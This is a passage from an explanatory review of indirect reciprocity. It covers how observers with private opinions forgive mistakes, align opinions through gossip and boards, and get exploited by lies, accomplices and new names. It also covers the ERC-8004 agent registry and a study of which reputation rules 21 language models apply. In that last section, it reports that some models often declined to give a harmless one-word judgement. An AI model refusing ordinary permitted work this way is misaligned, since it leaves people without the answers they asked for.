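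L1 and Staying have the same weakness towards unconditional helpers, but they don't reward free riders for refusing each other. Their followers could therefore return after free riders took over, and the population cycled between the norm, unconditional help and free riding. Free riders still dominated about two thirds of the time. Under Staying, if all agents start with bad reputations, nobody ever becomes good, because a bad donor can become good only by helping a good recipient.

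Only Consistent Standing clearly outcompeted both unconditional strategies, but average cooperation rarely exceeded 65% when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of encounters that agents saw. Even when every agent followed this norm and saw every encounter, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%. Populations using the norm always recover from a single disagreement, but slowly, and new errors occur in the meantime. Additional simulations suggested that followers of norms that differ from Consistent Standing in a single entry could also invade such populations.

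Fujimoto and Ohtsuki say the results for Simple Standing conflict because the two studies tested different things. They tested whether rare invaders earn more than an established population. Hilbe and colleagues simulated a small population over a very long time, so the results also depended on chance takeovers and on whether a rule could return after one. The benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) matters too. At b/c = 5, which Hilbe and colleagues used in their main simulations, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's later analysis predicts that unconditional helpers will invade Simple Standing when errors are rare. The two studies therefore agree on how Simple Standing begins to fail, and the stable populations in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's earlier paper depend on excluding helpers that never misjudge anyone.

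## Making one observer's judgement more tolerant of mistakes

When opinions are private, an observer that misreads one act may refuse to help an honest agent, and others may then blame the observer. The observer can reduce this risk without consulting others by being slower to condemn. But free riders can also benefit from this tolerance, and how much they gain depends on how the observer forgives.

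### Scores instead of verdicts

An observer can keep a score for each agent instead of a single good or bad label. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) uses whole-number scores, which range from −5 to 5 in the main simulations. The observer judges each act it sees by its usual assessment rule, then raises the donor's score by one if it approves or lowers it by one if it disapproves, within the limits of the scale. Agents start at 0 and count as good if their score is 0 or higher. The observer uses these good or bad labels whenever its rule requires a reputation.

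Suppose U has given T a score of 5 and then misreads T's help as a refusal. T's score falls to 4, so U still considers T good, keeps helping it, and approves of others that help it. The next time U sees T help a good recipient, the score returns to 5. U would have to make six such mistakes in a row to consider T bad. A newcomer starts at 0, so a single mistake lowers its score to −1 and U considers it bad.

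Scores also speed up recovery from disagreements. Schmid and colleagues found that under Stern Judging, with a scale from −3 to 3 and no further errors, resolving one disagreement took about 1.3 times as many encounters as there were agents. For 50 agents, that is about 65 encounters, compared with about 175 when observers use only two labels.

To see which norms would last, they repeated the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues with scores instead of two labels. Agents followed L1, L2 (Consistent Standing) and L7 (Staying) more than 80% of the time, and L8 (Judging) almost 70%. With two labels, only Consistent Standing had done so well. Cooperation was almost 90% under L1, L2 and L7, and stayed above 80% when observers misread 10% of actions instead of 5%.

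L3 to L6, which include Simple Standing and Stern Judging, still lost to free riders, which earn approval under these norms by refusing to help each other. Scores correct occasional errors, but they don't prevent this approval, because the norms prescribe it. Schmid and colleagues conclude that when information is private and noisy, a successful norm must not reward such refusals.

Cooperation was highest when the reputation scale had an intermediate number of levels, because observers with a very long scale take longer to correct their mistakes and may keep helping defectors. On a scale from −5 to 5, for example, an agent with the top score can refuse to help five good recipients and still count as good. Very short scales can also do badly. Agents followed Consistent Standing 89% of the time with two levels but only 46% with three.

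These populations contained only three kinds of agent: those that follow one norm, those that always help and those that always refuse. Scores make it easier for an agent to refuse some of the time and still keep a good reputation. The table shows what different agents would earn from one turn as donor and one as recipient. It assumes that everybody else follows the norm and has a good reputation, that b = 5 and c = 1, and that 5% of actions are misread.

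| Scale | Always help | Help 70% of the time | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad only | 3.75 | 2.70 | 0.25 |
| −1 to 1 | 3.99 | 3.65 | 0.26 |
| −3 to 3 | 4.00 | 4.08 | 0.00 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 0.00 |

Long reputation scales stop agents that never help, but they reward agents that refuse only some of the time. On the longest scale, an agent that turns away three in ten recipients still has a good reputation with 99% of observers, so it saves more by refusing than it loses by being refused. Agents that follow the rule earn the same as agents that always help, since they have almost nobody to refuse.

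### Forgiving at random

Random forgiveness works well between partners that meet repeatedly. Under tit-for-tat, an agent copies its partner's last action, so one failed payment can start a long series of refusals. Under generous tit-for-tat, an agent sometimes helps after being refused, and its partner then helps again.

Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, tried two ways of making the leading eight rules more tolerant of mistakes. Under assessment generosity, an observer sometimes assigns a good reputation when the rule prescribes a bad one. Under action generosity, a donor sometimes helps when the rule prescribes refusal.

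If observers forgive 5% of the time and U misreads T's help as a refusal, T keeps a good reputation with U only one time in twenty. Observers also forgive acts they have read correctly, and because they forgive independently of one another, this creates new disagreements. When K refuses a good recipient, about one observer in twenty will still consider K good. That observer may later help K, and if it sees M refuse K, it will blame M for a refusal that most others think justified.

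The table shows the effect in a population of 30 followers of L1, 30 unconditional helpers and 30 free riders, with 5% of actions misread. The last column adds together the help that followers give to free riders they consider good and the help they give out of generosity.

| Generosity | Followers' bad opinions of each other | Followers' good opinions of free riders | Chance that a follower helps a free rider |
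|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Assessment, 5% | 12.5% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Action, 5% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 12.0% |

Action generosity slightly improves followers' opinions of each other because observers can see the help, whereas assessment generosity is a private decision to forgive that they can't see. But free riders benefit from both kinds. When Schmid and colleagues let strategies compete, free riders averaged 66% of the population without generosity, 67% with action generosity and 79% with assessment generosity.

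They explain the contrast with repeated partners by pointing out that, under many of the leading eight, a generous donor may lose its good reputation with observers who think the recipient is bad, in addition to paying c. This can't be the reason under L1, where helping always earns approval. Under L1, generosity makes it harder for followers to displace free riders, because free riders get more help.

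Action generosity increased cooperation only under Staying, and worked best when donors forgave about 8% of the time. In one comparison, it raised the share of time that agents followed Staying from 24% to 27%, but free riders still dominated most of the time.

### Reserving judgement

Under Staying, an observer keeps its opinion of a donor that meets a bad recipient, whether or not the donor helps. If the observer is wrong about the recipient, it therefore avoids condemning donors that help, as Stern Judging would require, and approving of all donors that refuse, as Simple Standing would require.

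This last difference changes how observers judge free riders. Suppose an observer considers 10% of agents bad and reverses 3% of its judgements. Under Simple Standing, it thinks well of a free rider about 12% of the time, mostly because it last saw the free rider refuse an agent it considers bad. Under Staying, it does so only 3% of the time.

*Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) compared five rules in populations of 100 agents with private opinions. On average, only about one agent observed each encounter. Each run started with a population of discriminators, with b/c = 3 and both error rates at 3%. The table shows how many of 100 runs still had free riders in the minority after 100 generations.

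| Assessment rule | Runs with free riders in the minority |
|---|---|
| Staying | 97 |
| Simple Standing | 77 |
| Image Scoring | 72 |
| Shunning | 35 |
| Stern Judging | 9 |

Staying also needed fewer discriminators to start with. About 15% were enough to make cooperation likely, compared with about 40% under Simple Standing.

Under both rules, discriminators coexisted with unconditional helpers. Okada and colleagues credit the helpers with raising cooperation, because helpers never refuse an honest agent over a mistaken opinion. But the two strategies earned almost the same payoffs, so their shares of the population drifted, and some populations eventually collapsed.

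Staying did much worse in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, but these covered a much longer period, so free riders had many more chances to take over. Reserving judgement seems to delay such takeovers rather than prevent them.

### Looking at more than one act

An observer can also base its opinion on several acts. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) models an observer that samples M of a donor's past acts and judges each by its assessment rule. The observer considers the donor good if it approves of at least a share q of those acts. With M = 2 and q = 1/2, one good act out of two is enough, a rule the paper calls "look twice, forgive once". With Image Scoring as the assessment rule, this is Berger's Tolerant Scoring. The paper also combines it with second-order rules.

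If an observer approves of a single act with probability s, it approves of at least one of two acts with probability 1 − (1 − s)² and both with probability s². The table shows how often an observer using Image Scoring would consider different donors good if assessment and execution errors each occurred 2% of the time.

| Donor | One act | Two acts, both must be good | Two acts, one must be good |
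|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 96.1% | 92.3% | 99.8% |
| Helps half the time | 49% | 24% | 74% |
| Always refuses | 2.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% |

As the middle column shows, more information can hurt because an observer that demands a perfect record is more likely to come across a mistake and then refuse to help an honest agent. Other observers may count that refusal against it. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that, under every rule they tested and for any number of acts, these strict discriminators did worse against agents that always help or always refuse than discriminators who saw only one act did.

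With forgiveness, even Stern Judging can work with private opinions. If x is the share of bad opinions among discriminators and opinions are independent, an observer disapproves of a single act with probability 2x(1 − x). An observer that forgives one act in two has to disapprove of both, so the new share is

[2x(1 − x)]².

A 1% share of bad opinions therefore falls to 0.04% instead of rising to 2%. Even if half of all opinions start out bad, the share falls to 25%, 14%, 6% and then 1% in successive rounds of judgement, as long as there are no further errors. These figures apply only if the two acts come from separate encounters, because watching the same disputed encounter twice would help much less.

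With b/c = 5 and both error rates at 2%, populations that looked twice and forgave once were stable under all four basic rules, and donors tried to help in more than 99.8% of encounters. But under Stern Judging, such agents must start as a sizeable group to establish themselves in a population of free riders, because some free riders have good reputations and receive help.

Michel-Mata and colleagues then added competitors:

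- **Strict discriminators.** A small share of them coexisted with forgiving ones under Image Scoring and Simple Standing. Under Stern Judging and Shunning, only the forgiving ones remained.
- **Observers that sample more acts.** When observers could sample up to ten acts for free and required half to be good, they usually evolved to sample only two. Those that sampled more were better at recognizing cooperative agents, but this also made them more forgiving towards agents that sampled less and occasionally refused them.
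- **Users of another assessment rule.** Forgiving discriminators could still do well when some agents used Image Scoring and others Stern Judging. Cooperation exceeded 97.5% in the populations where only discriminators remained.

However, the rule's advantage over unconditional help is very small. Under Image Scoring, in a population that follows the rule, a follower earns 3.913 per pair of turns and an unconditional helper earns 3.912. That difference is enough to keep the rule stable in the infinitely large population that Michel-Mata and colleagues modelled, but in a community of 50 agents unconditional helpers could easily take over by chance.

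An agent that never helps earns only about 0.19, but one that refuses a tenth of recipients at random earns 3.931, slightly more than an agent that follows the rule. Michel-Mata and colleagues confirm that agents that help between 80% and 100% of the time can invade a population where everyone looks twice and forgives once. A mixture of forgiving and strict discriminators could keep these agents out, because the strict ones punish occasional refusals.

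### Adding first-hand experience

An agent that has dealt with a partner before can compare the partner's reputation with its own experience. Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026), in *A model of local and global reciprocity*, study agents that belong to small neighbourhoods and also deal with strangers. Agents see how their neighbours behave within the neighbourhood, but know only the public reputations of strangers. Observers use Image Scoring.

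Kawakatsu and colleagues first considered agents that use tit-for-tat with neighbours and discriminate by reputation with strangers. Tit-for-tat protects them against unconditional helpers, and discriminating protects them against free riders. They can therefore resist both if neither kind of encounter is too common. In neighbourhoods of two, a suitable balance exists if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ) × (1 − μe)],

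where μ and μe are again the probabilities of assessment and execution errors. This is the same threshold as for Stern Judging under public assessment without perception errors. If both probabilities are 10%, b has to be at least 1.39 times c. Larger neighbourhoods make this harder. The test is also limited, because it compares a newcomer only with its own neighbours.

They also found that cooperation was highest when agents helped any neighbour that had a good reputation or had helped in its last local encounter. So when a neighbour's reputation conflicts with its recent behaviour, agents should act on whichever is favourable. If agents can forgive only some of the time, it is usually better to overlook a recent refusal because of a good reputation than to overlook a bad reputation because of recent help. The reverse holds when errors are rare and agents are already very forgiving.

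Suppose T means to help a stranger but the payment fails. T gets a bad public reputation, but its neighbour still helps because T's last local act was good. If T's payment to the neighbour fails instead, T's last local act and its public reputation usually both turn bad, because local acts also count towards public reputations. The neighbour will then refuse to help T until T repairs its reputation by helping somebody else. The two sources therefore offer less protection against mistakes than two independent records would.

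A free rider, a neighbour that always refuses to help, can get help only if an assessment error has given it a good reputation. When Kawakatsu and colleagues set both error rates at 1.25%, this was rare, and the most forgiving strategy could resist free riders. At 20%, free riders could invade neighbourhoods of two but not of three, where the two other neighbours kept helping each other.

*Reputation or personal experience?* describes a similar strategy, called tolerant integrated reciprocity. An agent using it refuses to cooperate only if its partner has refused it before and has a bad reputation. In simulations with errors in both actions and assessments, the strategy maintained cooperation under more assessment rules than reputation alone did. It was most robust when observers used the Standing rule.

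An agent that treats some partners worse than others could exploit this strategy. A seller with thousands of satisfied customers could cheat the same buyer repeatedly, and the buyer would keep dealing with it as long as its reputation stayed good. Direct experience would be a better guide here, though agents that meet only once have none to use. *The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity* reports simulations in which agents came to rely on direct experience when they met often or when outside information was especially noisy.

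### Memory, mistakes and exploitation

The table compares what each method requires and how a free rider could take advantage of it.

| Method | What an observer needs | What can turn it against an honest helper | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from −5 to 5 | A running score for each agent | One mistake at the starting score, six in a row at the top | Agents that refuse some of the time |
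| Random forgiveness | One label for each agent | Usually one mistake | All free riders, to a limited extent |
| Staying | One label for each agent | One mistake about an encounter with a good recipient | Free riders, if unconditional helpers become too common |
| Look twice, forgive once | Two past acts, and for second-order rules an opinion of each recipient | Two mistakes | Agents that occasionally refuse |
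| Experience and reputation | The partner's last relevant act and its reputation | Bad information from both sources | Agents that keep one of the two records good |

Memory is unlikely to be the main constraint for software, since a score on an eleven-point scale takes only four bits. Access to information is a bigger problem, because an observer has to watch an agent for some time before its score means much. Looking twice, by contrast, works immediately if there is a reliable record of past acts.

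Scores and repeated observation offer the best protection against isolated mistakes, but they also let agents occasionally refuse to help with little harm to their reputations. The right amount of tolerance therefore depends on how common mistakes are. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that observers evolved to forgive more when errors were more frequent, or when help took less from the helper relative to what it gave the recipient.

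## Bringing observers' opinions into line

An observer that forgives mistakes may still disagree with everyone else about who is good. Other repairs are meant to make observers agree by having them exchange opinions, follow a common source, or learn from how others treat an agent, though sometimes they all end up sharing the same mistake.

### How much agreement a norm needs

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) treats public and private assessment as two ends of one scale. It measures agreement with two probabilities, h_G and h_B, which are the chances that a second agent thinks a recipient good when a first agent thinks the recipient good or bad, respectively. Under public assessment, h_G = 1 and h_B = 0. If opinions are independent, both equal h, the overall share of good opinions.

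A donor's next reputation depends on what the observer thinks of the recipient, but the donor knows only its own opinion. The two stability conditions for public assessment therefore turn into averages. Let ΔG stand for R(G, C) − R(G, D), and ΔB for R(B, C) − R(B, D). Discriminating is stable if

- for recipients the donor thinks good, [h_G × ΔG + (1 − h_G) × ΔB] × b > c
- for recipients the donor thinks bad, [h_B × ΔG + (1 − h_B) × ΔB] × b < c

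With independent opinions the two brackets are equal, so one can't be above c/b while the other is below it, and no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable. Murase and Hilbe show that this also holds for scores and higher-order rules, because an agent that helps at random, at the followers' average rate, earns as much as the followers do.

The amount of agreement needed depends on the rule. Suppose b = 5, c = 1, and the only errors are assessment errors, at a rate of 1%. Under Stern Judging, when a donor thinks a recipient is good, the observer must agree at least 60% of the time, or the donor does better not to help. Simple Standing needs only 20% agreement here, but when a donor thinks a recipient is bad, at least 80% of observers must agree, or the donor does better to help everyone. When everyone watches every act, only about half of observers agree that the recipient is bad, which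 explains why Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found an upper limit of 2 on b/c for Simple Standing. Image Scoring gains nothing from agreement, because helping improves a donor's reputation equally whether the observer thinks the recipient is good or bad.

These conditions cover only deviants that act differently. Murase and Hilbe point out that an agent with a different assessment rule might still invade, particularly if its rule produced more agreement.

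### How much gossip is enough

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, model how gossip produces agreement. Each agent first forms its own opinion of every other agent from one randomly chosen act. The agents then gossip. At each step, a random agent copies another's opinion of a third. Gossip doesn't change the average share of good opinions, but it reduces disagreement to e^−τ of its initial level, where τ measures how long the gossip lasts.

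The table combines this with the stability conditions, again with 1% assessment errors.

| Disagreements removed by gossip | Good opinions, Stern Judging | Stable b/c, Stern Judging | Good opinions, Simple Standing | Stable b/c, Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None | 91% | None |
| 10% | 55% | Above 5.2 | 94% | 1.08 to 1.2 |
| 25% | 66% | Above 2.1 | 97% | 1.05 to 1.4 |
| 50% | 91% | Above 1.12 | 98% | 1.03 to 2.1 |
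| 75% | 98% | Above 1.03 | 99% | 1.02 to 4.1 |
| All | 99% | Above 1.02 | 99% | Above 1.02 |

Stern Judging gains the most from gossip. At b/c = 5 it becomes stable once gossip removes slightly more than 10% of disagreements (τ = 0.11), although donors still refuse almost half of all recipients at that point. When gossip removes half of the disagreements, Stern Judging does as well as Simple Standing does with no gossip. Simple Standing starts with much more cooperation, but at b/c = 5 gossip has to remove 79% of disagreements before discriminators can resist unconditional helpers.

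Even 10% requires each agent in a community of 50 to copy somebody's opinion of every other agent about three times before it next observes that agent. For Simple Standing, the figure is nearly 40 times. Both figures grow in proportion to the size of the community, because two random agents are less likely to have got their opinions from the same source. This fits Murase and Hilbe's suggestion that the difficulty of aligning opinions limits how large a cooperative group can become.

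Kawakatsu and colleagues also let agents consult a single gossip source, which is far more efficient. Two agents who both consult it always agree about a third agent, so if each consults it with probability Q, a share Q² of disagreements disappears. Consulting the source 32% of the time is then enough for Stern Judging, and 89% for Simple Standing, regardless of community size.

The table also applies to a community split into gossip groups that agree internally. With K equal groups, two random agents share a group with probability 1/K, which has the same effect as removing 1/K of disagreements. At b/c = 5, Stern Judging can therefore remain stable with at most nine groups. Kessinger and colleagues report that Simple Standing keeps out free riders with any number of groups, in an example with b = 2 and c = 1. Unconditional helpers are harder to keep out, and at b/c = 5 Simple Standing fails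 to do so with two or more groups.

### Institutions that publish verdicts

In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, a board of Q members watches the population and broadcasts one verdict on each agent. A strict board calls an agent good only if all members approve, while a tolerant board requires only one approval.

A rule that fails with a one-member board can work with two members. Under Shunning, with assessment and execution errors of 2% each, about 34% of discriminators have good reputations when a single observer judges for everybody. The share rises to 99.8% when two members each judge a separate act using the public record and one approval is enough. This is similar to looking twice and forgiving once, but everyone shares the board's verdict, so forgiveness doesn't create new disagreements. In the paper's simulations of 50 agents, tolerant boards did best under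 Image Scoring and Shunning, while strict boards did best under Stern Judging and Simple Standing. Two members usually produced as much cooperation as a larger board.

Under Stern Judging, agents that judge for themselves initially gain from following a strict board because they give less help. With private opinions, everyone looks good to half of the population whatever they do, and a discriminator earns 2.00 per pair of turns at b/c = 5. An agent that follows a strict board of two considers only a quarter of the others good, because both members have to approve. It still receives help half of the time but gives it only a quarter of the time, so it earns 2.25. If the board is tolerant, its first follower helps three quarters of recipients and earns only 1.75. A strict board can therefore attract followers one by one, and cooperation rises as they become common. Once everyone follows the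 board, an agent that returns to its own judgement earns less, because it sometimes refuses to help recipients that everyone else considers good.

The paper also considers observers that judge a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient, which it calls empathy. A discriminator that refuses to help an agent it believes to be bad then keeps its good reputation, even if the observer believes that agent is good. Populations that already judge this way usually have less to gain from a board and are less likely to adopt one.

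### Judging the recipient too

Observers can also reach agreement without talking or following anyone, by paying attention to how others treat an agent. In a 2026 study by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues, summarized by Kobe University, observers with private opinions update their view of the recipient as well as the donor. The most effective rule for updating their view of the recipient was "recipient image scoring", under which observers judge an agent good if it gets help and bad if it is refused.

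In the earlier example, T helps somebody and one observer, U, mistakenly marks T as bad. Suppose observers judge donors by Simple Standing and recipients by recipient image scoring.

1. V meets T and helps. U approves of V, as Simple Standing approves of all help.
2. U has also seen T get help, so it marks T as good. Everyone agrees again, although T has done nothing and nobody has told U that it was wrong.

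Without the second step, U would have to wait until T helped somebody before clearing T. Under Stern Judging the repair is less complete. U judges V by T's old reputation, so it marks V as bad while it clears T. U now thinks only V is bad, where previously it would have thought both were. It clears V when V next helps somebody U thinks good.

The same mechanism can also spread U's mistake. If U meets T before anyone else does, U refuses to help, and the others mark U as bad for refusing a good recipient and T as bad for getting no help. Everyone now shares U's mistaken view of T. Later donors refuse T with general approval, and each refusal confirms T's bad reputation. T can regain a good reputation only by helping somebody when it is next the donor. Tham warns that among people, treating someone badly because others do could contribute to exclusion or bullying, but she leaves the question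 of whether people actually form reputations this way to future research.

Tham's team also searched more than a million combinations of rules and found 61 norms that were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable. All 61 updated the recipient's reputation in some way. This doesn't show that other ways of bringing observers' opinions into line are unnecessary, and the team expects that gossip, institutions and recipient assessment may have evolved together.

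Under public assessment there are no disagreements to remove, and in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* the useful update was nearly the opposite of one that removes them. It gave a bad recipient a good reputation after a good donor had refused to help it. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2024) shows more generally that such forgiveness requires a higher benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c. In its model, observers update the donor's reputation after a share q of encounters and the recipient's after the rest. Forgiving rules then need b/c to exceed 1/q, while unforgiving rules, under which a refused recipient stays bad, only need it to exceed 1.

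Recipient image scoring is one of the unforgiving rules. With q = 1/2 and both error rates at 1%, Glaubitz and Fu's formulas give about 95% cooperation for it and 97.5% for the most forgiving rule. Recipient image scoring is the least cooperative of the four types they compare, so it has an advantage only when there are disagreements to resolve.

### Lies, accomplices and new names

A donor that wants to avoid the cost c of helping can spread a rumour that the recipient is bad and then refuse to help. If b/c = 5 and there are no errors, the conditions above imply that the donor benefits from this lie under Simple Standing when more than 80% of observers believe it. Under Stern Judging the threshold is only 40%, because observers who believe the rumour would also condemn the donor for helping. Stern Judging, which gains the most from gossip, is therefore also easier to exploit with false gossip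 than Simple Standing.

*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* points out an easier way to exploit empathy. A donor need only claim that it has a low opinion of all its partners, whether or not anyone else thinks they are bad.

A board makes every agent's reputation depend on a few members. If one approval is enough, a free rider can get a good reputation with everyone by bribing one member. If approval has to be unanimous, one hostile member can ruin any agent's reputation. A larger board that decides by majority is harder to capture, but it may not produce the most cooperation under the assessment rule in use.

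Accomplices are a particular danger when observers judge recipients. Two accounts with the same owner can pass a payment back and forth at almost no cost. Under Stern Judging alone, two bad accounts can't restore each other's reputations this way, because helping a bad recipient is bad. But if observers also use recipient image scoring, the account that receives the payment becomes good at once, and the other account can then become good by helping it.

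An agent can also abandon a bad reputation by taking a new name. If newcomers start out good, a free rider can refuse to help, register under a new name and refuse again. This beats honest helping whenever a new identity costs less than c, the cost of one act of help. A community can make identities more expensive, or it can let newcomers start out bad, so that a new name is no better than a damaged one. The second option hurts honest newcomers, who each miss an average of one act of help, worth b, before they have a chance to prove themselves.

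Finally, someone has to do the judging, and even with public reputations, discriminators earn only slightly more than unconditional helpers. If keeping track of reputations costs more than the difference, agents do better to help everyone without checking. In 2016, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai proposed giving a bad reputation to agents that don't pay their share of the cost of assessment. Agents may also benefit from passing on information. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* argues that agents cooperate with gossipers because gossipers spread reputations, and that this cooperation lets gossipers multiply.

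### What a registry for AI agents records

Software agents already have a public source to consult. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on blockchains (shared ledgers that nobody can rewrite without others noticing), went live on Ethereum in January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another collects feedback from its clients. In the donation game, the agent providing a service would be the donor and the client the recipient. The match is loose because clients usually pay, but an agent can still do good work, do bad work or turn a client away.

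The table compares what a second-order rule needs with what the specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, provides.

| What the observer needs | What the registry holds |
|---|---|
| Who the donor was | The rated agent's number, always |
| Whether it helped or refused | A score from 0 to 100, with optional tags |
| Who the recipient was | The client's address, which need not belong to a registered agent |
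| The recipient's standing at the time | No field for it |

The registry's biggest gap is that it doesn't record refusals. According to the specification, an agent signs an authorization for feedback when it accepts a task. An agent that declines the task signs nothing, so the client it turned away can't rate it. Observers therefore can't use the registry to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones. A low score shows only that a client was dissatisfied with work the agent had agreed to do.

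The deployed contracts are more open. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that bars only those who control an agent from rating it. A client that the agent turned away could then complain, but nothing in the feedback format shows that the complaint is about a refusal, unless raters agree on a tag for it. The fields listed in Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) don't include the client's reputation either.

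An observer can sometimes reconstruct that reputation. The ledger keeps the order of all feedback, including feedback that clients later withdrew, so a program can replay the record up to the encounter. This works if the client is itself a registered agent, used an address linked to its registration, and had already received ratings for its own work. The observer must also know when the encounter happened, because the client may post its feedback much later. Reconstruction is harder for programs that run on the blockchain itself, since the specification's functions for reading feedback return scores without dates.

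The earliest version of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) was better suited to this because it required clients to register too, so each piece of feedback would have connected two agents with identities. The later version dropped this requirement, which makes leaving feedback easier but means many recipients have no standing to look up. A forum analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that feedback from one agent to another is rare.

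A common record doesn't guarantee common opinions either. Ethereum leaves complex scoring to outside services and expects many of them to appear. These services may trust different reviewers, so two agents that use different services can read the same ledger and disagree about the same client. Because observers would still assess the shared evidence privately, Stern Judging would be risky unless most of them used the same service.

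The evidence is also weak so far. Xiong and colleagues examined all feedback on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, for Sybil behaviour, in which one party poses as many.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | Median cost of manipulating a reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
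| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

*AgentValve* (2026) found that more than 98% of the feedback contained neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top score was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. No assessment rule can compensate for this lack of evidence, because all of them depend on the encounter having taken place.

Identities are just as easy to manipulate. Each one is a token that its owner can sell, and the feedback stays attached to the agent's number after the sale. A good reputation is worth b to whoever holds it, so an agent that is about to leave can sell its reputation to a free rider. Agents can also hold several identities at once. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its developer's own agent, which runs on three blockchains and has three separate scores, with no proof on the blockchains that the scores belong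 to the same agent.

Another proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, would let agents publish endorsements and denials of each other, where a denial means refusing to rely on another agent at all. An observer could then check whether a donor had already denied the recipient it refused to help, which the observer needs to know to judge with empathy. But a donor could deny everyone in advance and use this to excuse every refusal.

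ERC-8004 could support a second-order rule without a new standard. Its optional feedback file accepts additional fields, so a marketplace could require the client's agent number, the time the provider accepted or declined, and proof of any payment. The marketplace would also have to log declined requests itself and publish one method for turning scores into good or bad reputations.

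## Which rules language models apply when asked to judge

An AI agent may have no assessment rule written into it and instead describe an encounter to a language model and ask it to judge the donor. The rule is then whatever pattern the model's answers follow, and nobody designed that pattern to sustain cooperation. Researchers can still measure it as a second-order rule by recording how often the model calls the donor good in each of four cases, in which the donor either helps or refuses a recipient whose reputation is either good or bad.

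### Turning answers into a rule

Pires and colleagues measured which rules 21 models from nine developers apply. In a typical prompt, the model knows two people, Alice and Omar, and remembers that it thought Omar was bad the last time it saw him deal with somebody. Omar now asks Alice for money, and she refuses. The model has to give its opinion of Alice in one word, "good" or "bad".

The researchers generated the prompts by combining five templates, 16 names and nine contexts, such as a request for money or for help with a problem. The names make 240 ordered pairs of donor and recipient, so each of the four entries has 5 × 240 × 9 = 10,800 prompts, for a total of 43,200. Each entry is the average of the model's judgments, with "good" counted as 1, "neutral" as 0.5 and "bad" as 0. If a model calls donors good in 30% of the cases where they refuse a bad recipient, and bad in the rest, its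 R(B, D) is 0.3.

The average excludes unusable answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, mainly when the donor had refused to help or when the prompt didn't mention the cost of helping. Llama 2 13B often wrote long explanations that contained both words. The entries for donors who refused to help are therefore less certain for these three models than for the rest.

### Agreement about good recipients, disagreement about bad ones

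When the recipient was good, nearly all the models gave the same judgments as the four basic rules. Nineteen of the 21 always approved of helping, while Gemma 2 27B approved 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 85%. The table gives the remaining three entries. Its last column is R(B, C) − R(B, D), the extra chance of a good reputation that a donor gets by helping a bad recipient instead of refusing.

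| Model | Refuse good | Help bad | Refuse bad | Gap for bad recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.83 | −0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Grok 2 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
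| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
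| DeepSeek V3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Most of the models almost always approved of helping a bad recipient, as Image Scoring and Simple Standing both do. They fall at different points between those two rules because they differed in how often they excused a refusal to help one. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model near Stern Judging. The paper's methods section misprints Stern Judging's entries as 1, 0, 0, 0, which are the entries for Shunning. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fall between Image Scoring and Shunning, since they hardly ever excused a refusal and approved of helping a bad recipient only about half the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

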